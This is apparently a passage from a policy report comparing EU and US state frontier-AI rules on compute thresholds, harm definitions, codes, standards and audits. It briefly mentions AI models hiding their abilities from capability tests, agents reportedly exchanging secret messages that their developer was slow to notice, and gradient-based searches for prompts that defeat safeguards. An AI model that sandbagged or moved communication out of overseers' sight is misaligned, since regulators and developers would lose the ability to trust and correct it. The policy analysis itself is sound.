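Models like C are plausible because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, purportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS adds that the compute leading up to it seems to have cost much more. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators later removed that tier. CSIS suggests they probably realised that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

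Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which makes the model more capable without increasing its training compute. Raising or lowering the legal threshold would not fix this, because it would still count only the compute used in training.

Fixed lines can also cover too many models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counted around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. By those counts, the EU's upper line covers about eighteen models and the US line covers three.

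The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch has to estimate what developers do not publish. CSIS concludes from the count that the main US duties would cover only OpenAI and xAI, but METR also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to the state laws. This uncertainty is a weakness of compute thresholds, because outsiders cannot easily check a company's claim that it falls below one.

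The number of models above these lines is also growing quickly. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's upper line within months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the US line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, a line that lawmakers meant for frontier models would include many ordinary ones. In the US, the revenue threshold would still limit how many companies have the fuller duties. The EU has no such limit, so providers covered by its rules would have to seek exemptions one model at a time.

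Lawmakers can change the thresholds, but they have been slow to do so. The European Commission acknowledges that it must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold would spare providers of ordinary models, but the Commission would have to find even more small, capable models by other means.

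### Alternatives to a compute line

A law could instead regulate companies, selecting developers by their revenue or spending on AI research and covering all their advanced models. If Model C came from a large laboratory, such a law would cover it without anyone counting operations. It would also cover models the laboratory only uses internally and improvements it makes after training. The US states already do this in part, but their revenue threshold applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold.

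Revenue alone is a poor measure for this purpose. A supermarket chain can have billions in revenue without developing a frontier model, and a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Research spending is better, and Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 uses it as an alternative to revenue. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which had not passed when CSIS compared the state bills, combines a company threshold with a model threshold. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous twelve months. This would include a cheap model from a big developer, but might not cover a small company that distilled a rival's model.

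Capability tests address the danger most directly, and would put Model C in the same class as equally capable models. The US executive order of June 2026 takes this approach to cyber abilities. But a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, so a developer cannot know its duties when it plans the training run. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a model might hide its abilities. The EU's legal definition refers to capabilities, and the Commission can adopt benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. However, LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave the criteria for systemic risk a low priority for 2026.

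Designation lets an authority use all this evidence without fixing a formula in advance. It is the only method in force that could bring Model C under the fuller duties. But the authority has to notice the model first, possibly after people have started using it, and a company below the threshold cannot be sure it will stay outside the rules.

California's legislators dropped a similar power from SB 53, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year. It must consider whether a company can determine its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets a company determine its status in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

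A law could also draw its line by perplexity, a long-established measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^(average loss), where the loss on each token is −ln(the probability the model gave it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures the result of training. If a developer found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, the compute total would fall but the models' perplexity would not change.

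However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so developers' models could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Model C might not cross it either, if it had learned its parent's skills without becoming equally good at predicting text in general. Regulators would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, since scores on different texts are not comparable.

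None of these measures works well alone. Compute is most useful as a simple first filter that lets companies anticipate scrutiny early. Tests and designation can then correct the filter's mistakes. The EU's rules provide for this combination, but the EU has so far done little to develop the second step. The US laws are easier to predict, but they depend on dangerous abilities remaining expensive to create.

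### Which harms count

The laws also differ on which dangers a covered developer must look for. Under the definition of catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois share, the harm must reach a minimum size in a single incident and come about in one of a few listed ways. The EU sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and its Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess.

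| | US states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | "Significant impact", with no figure |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Included |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Included | Not on the Code's list of four |
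| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not included | Included |
| Harm to fundamental rights | Not included | Can count as systemic |

The casualty threshold probably matters less than it seems. CSIS notes that earlier US bills set it at 100 deaths, but a model that could help someone release a pathogen would rarely endanger 60 people without also endangering 600. The definition also applies before anyone has died, because it covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event.

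The list of causes matters more. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on hospital computers and directed each step, and 60 patients died, the attack would probably fall outside the cyberattack category in the US laws because a human was in charge. A developer could therefore leave this danger out of its framework. The Code's cyber offence category has no such condition. A campaign of false messages that kept millions of people from voting would also fall outside the US definition, since it need not injure anyone or destroy property.

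The single-incident requirement creates another gap. If an AI agent stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be well above $1 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or 2,000. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others of how California and the EU handle incidents, which found no way to add up related incidents that are too small on their own.

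The US laws also exclude risk from information that is already public in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. However, the rule on causation is relatively strict for developers. Gluck points out that New York dropped earlier wording that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. It is now enough that the model would materially contribute to the harm.

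The argument for the narrow US list is that it concentrates effort on the worst outcomes and gives developers something they can test. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps with a virology task, but has no comparable test for whether it will damage fundamental rights. If the list is long and vague, developers may write long reports that contain little useful information. The argument for the EU's wider definition is that a model can do great damage to a society without killing anyone, and that only its developer may be able to see a pattern of harm across millions of users. This argument is strongest for manipulation, which researchers can study in controlled experiments. It is weaker for rights in general, because the harm usually depends on what an employer or public authority does with the model.

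## How much the law should specify: principles, rules, codes and standards

A traffic law can tell drivers to stay below 30 miles per hour, which is a rule, or to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. Drivers and police can apply the rule easily, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. Laws on frontier AI contain many principles. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity and relies on codes and technical standards for the details.

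### When a precise rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of timing. With a rule, legislators work out in advance what the law requires. With a principle, a judge or official works it out after someone has acted, and until then everyone affected has to guess. (Kaplow calls the broad kind a "standard", as American lawyers do, although a technical standard is usually a detailed document.) A rule therefore costs more to write but less to use. In simplified form, it is the cheaper choice when:

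number of uses × saving per use > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a detailed rule on testing models costs $10 million more to research and write than a general duty to test them properly. Each time a developer applies it, the rule saves $200,000 in legal and expert advice, so it pays for itself after 50 uses. If ten developers each release two models a year, that takes two and a half years. If new testing methods make the rule obsolete after eighteen months, it will have been used only 30 times, for a net loss of $4 million.

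Labels on AI-generated content suit a precise rule better, because many more companies need them. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on marking such content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the code for general-purpose models.

The small number of firms and the fast pace of change therefore favour principles for frontier models. So does the lack of incident data, since legislators would have to find out which precautions work before they could prescribe them. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily learn what it requires before they act. A principle gets much of its content from the first cases, and here the first case could be a catastrophe. A ruling on what testing would have been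 adequate would guide later developers but come too late to prevent that harm. If a precaution is known to prevent very large harms, a rule requiring it may be worthwhile even if it only ever applies to five companies.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how simple the law is. The 10^26 compute threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones because it is so simple. Legislators could add more conditions and still keep the advantages of a rule, as Michigan's bill does.

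### Principles need trust and a capable regulator

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) uses Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), as its main example. The FSA had eleven broad principles for businesses, alongside a handbook of several thousand pages. The principles let it punish Citigroup for trades that broke no detailed rule, because nobody had foreseen them. Traders at the bank wrote a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting several markets. The FSA relied on two principles, on due care and responsible organisation, to fine the bank £4 million and take back nearly £10 million in profit.

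An AI regulator might need the same flexibility. Few people writing rules in 2023 would have thought to forbid AI agents from exchanging secret messages, which OpenAI's agents reportedly did in July 2026.

But principles are harder to apply than to write. They are meant to give companies freedom, but a company that doesn't know what the regulator will accept may be too cautious to use that freedom. The regulator has to punish some breaches or nobody will take the principles seriously, yet if it punishes every honest misjudgement, companies will demand detailed rules. Managers may also start to ask whether the regulator would catch them instead of whether they are acting properly. Above all, Black argues that principles can build trust between companies and a regulator, but only work if some trust already exists.

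The financial crisis showed the danger of too much trust. The FSA was supposed to keep a "close and continuous" watch on Northern Rock, a bank that failed, but its monitoring was remote and occasional. Afterwards the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", as quoted in Black's *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*.

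A law that sets out only a few broad principles can need a large regulator to apply it. The FSA kept its eleven principles but changed how it supervised the largest banks. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began checking how risk controls worked in practice instead of accepting management's description of them. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25.

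There are so few frontier developers that officials could get to know each one well, which the FSA could not have done with the thousands of firms it supervised. But a financial regulator can also learn from customer complaints and losses, while an AI regulator depends heavily on what developers tell it. OpenAI was slow to notice those messages, so even an honest developer's account may be incomplete. Inspectors would need their own access to models and records.

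### Making companies plan

A regulator that can't write good rules can require companies to write their own. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches by the stage of a company's work they target. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Approach | Stage | Example in AI | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Action | Use a specified method to encrypt the model | Companies are alike and their technology is stable |
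| Performance-based | Result | Keep successful misuse below a set rate | The regulator can measure the result cheaply |
| Management-based | Planning | Write a safety framework | Results are hard to measure, and companies differ or change quickly |

Food safety is one of their main cases. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which doesn't detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each meat and poultry plant to analyse the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where it could remove or reduce them. The plant sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then checks that it stays within the limit, records the results and corrects any failure. The department doesn't have to approve this plan, but inspectors can review it and the records.

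Frontier safety frameworks work in much the same way, but they use capability thresholds instead of cooking temperatures. California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice are both management-based regulation.

The conditions in the table fit frontier AI fairly well. Nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so one detailed rule might suit them all today, but their methods change so quickly that it would soon be out of date.

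Food regulators can learn whether meat plants' safety plans work. Inspectors can take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the law however good its plan is. Public health officials also estimate how many people fall ill from unsafe food, which was about 76 million a year in the United States when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. An AI regulator can check whether a developer followed its framework, but has far less evidence on whether the framework prevents disasters. Tests of a model's capabilities are the closest equivalent to meat samples.

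Regulators also have to decide whether to make companies carry out their plans. A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer explain that planning alone could help because a company forced to look for improvements may find some that save it money. But delaying a profitable model doesn't save a developer money, so a duty only to plan would be least effective when safety measures are most expensive. SB 53 sensibly requires large developers to follow their frameworks as well as write them.

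### Starting with principles and hardening them into rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators start with broad duties, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, and that the law become more specific as good practices emerge. Regulators and independent experts would closely watch how developers meet those duties, and governments would urgently build up the expertise to judge the results.

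For each of nine safety practices, they ask how well anyone understands the risk, whether a known precaution reduces it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. Reporting duties can be specific from the start, because governments know roughly what information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities should stay broad, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model and the developer's own staff often know it best.

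The proposal rests on the assumptions that developers are in the best position to invent safeguards and can cope with some legal uncertainty, that they need supervision because their interests differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. If some of these are wrong, it may be better to start with rules, as American nuclear regulation did before later adopting a more principle-based approach.

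Since 2024, legislators have mostly followed the first part of this advice. The AI Act states its safety duties broadly, and SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. Both laws are more specific about reporting, as Schuett and colleagues recommended. But SB 53 leaves out the close oversight they also recommended, since no California official can reject a framework for being too weak. The EU is closer to the full proposal because its AI Office can challenge a developer's choices.

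The law has become more precise about procedure than about what level of risk is unacceptable. New York's law calls for frameworks written "in detail", Illinois will require independent audits, and the EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model. None of them sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. The pending FRONTIER Act would speed up the move to more precise rules by having a federal official write minimum requirements for frameworks.

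Elsewhere, few instruments are both precise and legally binding. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Most definitions are in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least effect.

When regulators start with principles, it is hard to know when they should move to rules. Schuett and colleagues set no date or test for the move, and a developer that prefers the freedom of principles can always argue that the science isn't ready. Regulators also know more than they did in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, now tests the latest models itself. A law could set a date by which the regulator must either turn each principle into a rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

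### One duty at three levels

The duty to protect a model's weights from theft shows what changes as the law becomes more specific. The technical standard in the last row is invented.

| Level | What the developer must do | What an inspector would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Principle, in the AI Act | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Was the protection good enough overall? |
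| Measure, in the Code | Set a security goal; encrypt stored weights, register the devices that hold them and restrict access, or use safeguards that achieve the same objectives | Did the developer take these steps, or do its alternatives work as well? |
| Technical standard | Keep encryption keys in a certified type of hardware, have two named employees approve every copy and keep access logs for a year | Do the equipment, approvals and logs match the text? |

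Suppose a criminal bribes both employees who approve copies of the weights. If the laboratory had ignored obvious warning signs, it might have failed to provide adequate security despite complying with every line of the standard. Suppose another laboratory limits how much data can leave its data centre, so that copying the weights would take months. It would satisfy the principle and probably the Code, but the standard would still require two signatures.

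A more detailed duty isn't necessarily stricter. The Code lets a developer set a security goal that doesn't cover attacks by foreign intelligence services, whereas a general duty to provide "adequate" protection might require the developer to defend an exceptionally dangerous model against them.

Schuett and colleagues place this duty midway between principles and rules. Good security depends on the details of each company's systems, and researchers are still learning how thieves might attack AI systems. But national security agencies know a lot about defending against skilled attackers, and some of that knowledge is classified. Because governments have this expertise, security is a better candidate for early rules than capability testing.

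### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act connects the three levels. Article 55 states the duties for the most capable models. Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must start by assuming that the provider has met the duties the standard covers.

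The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, but thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led it. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts, and the chairs also held separate workshops with model providers. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it as what the Commission calls an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance.

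The first signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, Anthropic and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed, but xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign.

For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This makes enforcement easier to predict. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They also have some influence over how the Code works in practice, through a task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses guidance and technical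 developments. The task force first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act in full and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest doing this by comparing those methods with the Code and explaining the gaps, so Meta has to take the Code into account even if it argues for a different approach. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

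The FSA had a similar arrangement for industry guidance, which it described as a "shield" and not a "sword". A firm that followed the guidance could use it as a defence, but departing from it was not in itself a breach. The EU's Code formally works the same way, but when the Commission judges a company that never signed against it, departing from the Code comes a little closer to being a breach.

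The Code gives a company less protection than a harmonised standard would. If a signatory followed all the Code's security measures and a foreign intelligence service stole its model anyway, the Commission could still ask whether "adequate" protection required more. It would have difficulty justifying a large fine, though, after promising to focus on the Code. If a harmonised standard contained the same measures, the company would have a legal presumption of compliance, which the Commission would have to rebut. A company such as Meta could also follow the standard without signing a voluntary pledge.

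### Who writes the standards and why they are late

Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send experts to a joint committee on AI. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, so a large company can take part more easily than a charity. The experts look for consensus on a draft, and then the national bodies comment and vote. Consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions but have no vote.

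ISO and IEC, which write international standards, use a similar process with members from around the world. Their ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. NIST, the US government's standards agency, works differently. Its staff write a document, invite public comments and revise it, with no vote by outside members. This can be faster, but it exposes the work to changes of government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. (China's TC260 is also under state direction.)

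The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline for several reasons. Legislators didn't finish the Act until 2024, so the experts started work while its requirements were still changing. They couldn't simply copy the international standards, because those mainly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. Few experts understand both machine learning and European product law, and reaching agreement among more than thirty countries takes time.

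In October 2025 the two associations agreed to speed up the most delayed standards, partly by letting a draft skip the final vote if it passed the first. This saves months but gives national bodies less chance to correct mistakes. If the standards still don't arrive, or if they prove inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption.

These delays mainly affect high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, because the Commission's 2023 request was about those systems. In late 2026, frontier developers still work mostly from the Code, along with general documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework, which describe how to manage risk but don't specify which test result makes a model too dangerous to release. Schuett and colleagues warn against putting too much detail into voluntary standards as well as laws, so they would not see this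 lack of detail only as a failure.

Standards can gain legal force in another way in California. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so if the developer promises in its framework to follow a voluntary NIST document, that promise becomes binding.

### Private bodies and public rules

Critics object that this system lets unelected experts decide what the law means. For example, a standard for hiring tools might have to settle how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. That is a political question, and the people answering it may work for companies that sell the software. The public also usually has to buy standards to read them. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified access to the harmonised standards the applicants had requested.

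Defenders reply that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write such details and would take too long to update them. Companies may also comply without following the standards. The Commission requests the standards and can refuse to publish a reference to one it considers inadequate, in which case following that standard creates no presumption of conformity. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators keep a similar power, especially where industry dominates a standards committee.

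The reply is convincing on encryption methods, which are an engineering question, but much less so on how much risk the public should bear. Legislators or a regulator could set the acceptable level of risk, and a standards committee could decide how to measure it.

Nobody yet has a good basis for setting that level for frontier models, so each developer still chooses its own limit. Any objection to letting a committee of companies, national delegates and unions make this decision applies even more strongly to letting a company make it alone.

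## Who should check developers' claims

Most of what regulators know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, decides how much risk is acceptable and writes the report. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who led the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Governments disagree about who else should check developers' claims.

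### Evaluations, audits and reviews of remaining risk

Suppose the laboratory behind the airline's chatbot has finished a successor and says it is safe to release. An outsider could check that claim in several ways:

- An evaluation measures what the model can do. Testers might find that 30% of untrained volunteers complete a difficult biology task with the model's help, compared with 10% without it.
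- An audit checks whether the company followed its procedures. The auditor might confirm that the laboratory ran every test its safety framework promised and published the results.
- A review of the remaining risk decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The reviewer would have to judge whether 30% is too high, given that skilled testers needed forty hours to get round the safeguards.

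A laboratory can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The table lists the checks each regime requires and includes a pilot programme that Connecticut will start in 2027.

| | Evaluation | Outside audit | Review of remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Required; Code signatories usually need outside evaluators | None | Developer justifies the risk to the AI Office, which can object but need not approve |
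| California and New York | Whatever the developer's framework promises | None | No outside review |
| Illinois | As above | Every year from 2028 | No outside review |
| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, against limits that the verifier proposes |
| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | None | None |
| China | Required before public launch, mainly on content | None | Regulator decides before launch, mainly on content |

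The American state laws don't separately require developers to evaluate their models. But METR points out that large developers must publish the risk assessments their frameworks call for, along with the results, so in effect they must carry out those assessments.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Under the text before the Illinois General Assembly, the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

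The developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The act doesn't require the state to license or approve auditors, so the developer chooses its own.

The developer must then provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read these documents on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The act doesn't specifically mention access to the model, so an auditor might read test records without running any tests.

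In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the rules. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it.

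The developer then has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report online. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials may ask to see the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details, so the people who enforce the law may know less than the auditor. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

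METR describes this as a procedural audit, because the auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the act doesn't require an assessment of whether the model is safe. For example, if the laboratory promises in its framework that outside biologists will test each model before release, the auditor can compare the date of their results with the release date. If the biologists finished two days after release, the auditor should record a deviation. But if the framework doesn't specify which version of the model the biologists should get, the laboratory could give them one that refuses most questions about viruses and still keep its promise.

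The audit could also compare the laboratory's public claims with its internal results, because the same section of the act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A laboratory would violate that section if it announced that its model gives no real help with pathogens when its own tests had shown that it does.

It is practical for audits to start with procedure, because an auditor can usually tell from documents whether a test took place, while there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a virus. An auditor can also read the passages that a developer withholds from journalists and researchers. Illinois requires such audits and will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own act only if that law requires comparable ones.

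### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code

The EU's Code focuses on evaluation. According to METR, it says signatories should engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, and again at least every six months for their most capable ones. The AI Act itself accepts internal evaluations, so Meta, which refused to sign the Code, can more easily argue that its own tests are enough.

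Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Besides the twenty business days, internal activations and written reasoning that the Code recommends for all evaluators of a model, they may get:

- its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next word
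- its gradients, which show how small changes to its numbers or its input would alter the output
- information about its training data, standing instructions and earlier test results

This access makes the tests harder to pass. With gradients, for instance, testers can automatically search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, a search that would take much longer by hand. But the Code calls only for "adequate" access, so a developer and an evaluator may disagree about what that means.

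Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the Code's requirements. The comparison is based partly on benchmark scores. The exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, where another four weeks of testing would probably find little. It is riskier when the benchmarks do not measure the ability that has changed. For example, a new model might match the old one on biology questions but be much better at planning a long experiment.

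The other exemption applies when a signatory has made reasonable efforts but cannot find a qualified evaluator. This could happen often. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. There are also no technical standards for these tests, so assessors may design them differently and reach results that are hard to compare. The shortage of evaluators benefits a developer that would prefer not to have outside testers, although it must still evaluate the model itself.

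Even with these exemptions, the rule was contentious. CSIS reports that companies objected that it went beyond the AI Act.

### Approved verifiers in Connecticut and a study in Virginia

Some advocates want private organisations to judge AI models under state supervision. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, compares it to financial auditing and product safety certification. Companies could choose to have an "independent verification organisation" check their products, in return for a seal of approval and some help in court.

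Virginia has only ordered a study of this model, although Fathom counts Virginia as the first state to advance it. The original bill would have had the state's information technology agency license verifiers, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. It creates no licences and gives verified companies no legal benefit.

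Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme in which the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five verification organisations. These organisations can check any AI model, frontier or not, if its developer volunteers. The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot runs until the end of March 2031.

Under the statute, each applicant proposes its own safety goals, although Fathom describes the state as setting the goals and the verifiers as working out how to test them. The applicant lists the harms it will check for, defines an acceptable level of risk for each, and suggests measurements and targets. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. This comes closer to an outside review of remaining risk than anything in the three state frontier laws, but a private organisation drafts the definition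 of acceptable risk.

That arrangement could lead verifiers to compete for customers by offering easy standards. But the department can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval, for example if its verification proves ineffective or misleading. It can also do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the verifier's methods were seriously deficient.

Verification gives a company a small legal benefit. If someone sues the company over an injury its model caused, and the verification covered that risk, the company can present the verification as evidence. The company doesn't get immunity, so the injured person can still win. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

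Evidence of verification is inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency takes a company to court, and in private suits that don't involve personal injury or property damage. A company could therefore have its model verified for data privacy and be unable to mention this in a privacy lawsuit. These limits protect the state from having to argue with its own approved verifiers, but they also give developers less reason to volunteer for verification.

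### Testing by governments

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain evaluate models themselves. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements with five developers to evaluate models' capabilities and national security implications before public release. That focus is better suited to assessing risks from cyberattacks and weapons than harm to fundamental rights.

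Government testers do not depend on fees from developers, and they can draw on classified knowledge of how attackers work. But they need access from developers, so an institute that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. Paid auditors face a similar conflict of interest.

If CAISI found that the laboratory's new model could shut down a power grid, it could tell the laboratory and other agencies, but it has no power to stop the release. The laboratory might add safeguards, delay the launch, or dispute the result and release the model anyway. The Commerce Department might then use export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The British institute could warn ministers, but they have no general power to block a model either.

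California's SB 53 could give government testers' findings more force. If a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model until it has fixed any severe problem the testers report, releasing the model anyway would break the law. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that promise, and a developer could remove it before the next release.

### Why California and New York dropped audits

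Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea under pressure from industry. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. New York's original RAISE bill also required audits, which met what CSIS calls fierce opposition. That requirement was gone by October 2025, when *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, noted that neither bill required outside audits. Both laws now require developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors. Michigan's pending bill still includes an audit requirement, as did the draft federal bill of June 2026.

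CCIA argued that mandatory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". It also said that European providers may use internal assessments instead of external ones. For companies that have signed the Code, this is true only if an exemption applies.

CCIA doesn't estimate what an audit would cost, but the companies these laws cover could probably afford one. A $5 million audit would take less than 1% of the revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois law, which includes an audit requirement. Staff time and the risk of exposing secrets may be a greater burden than the fee, although Illinois allows on-site reading, which reduces that risk.

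CCIA's doubt about safety is more persuasive, because an auditor can find a company fully compliant with a weak framework. That is a reason to add evaluations while keeping audits. An auditor can still discover that a company never ran a test it had promised, which the public would otherwise learn only from the company or a whistleblower.

### Conflicts of interest and a shortage of auditors

Financial auditing has long had problems with auditors who depend on their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, requires the lead partner to change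 every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

The Illinois act has no such rules on rotation or inspection. It forbids a "financial interest" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer consulting or model testing.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on a random selection of factories. The project assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

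This supports Anthropic's suggestion that an agency could assign evaluators to developers at random. Random assignment and central payment would work for AI audits too, but rechecking the results would be harder. A second reading of a chimney's emissions shows whether the first was roughly right, but two honest teams testing the same model may get different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities.

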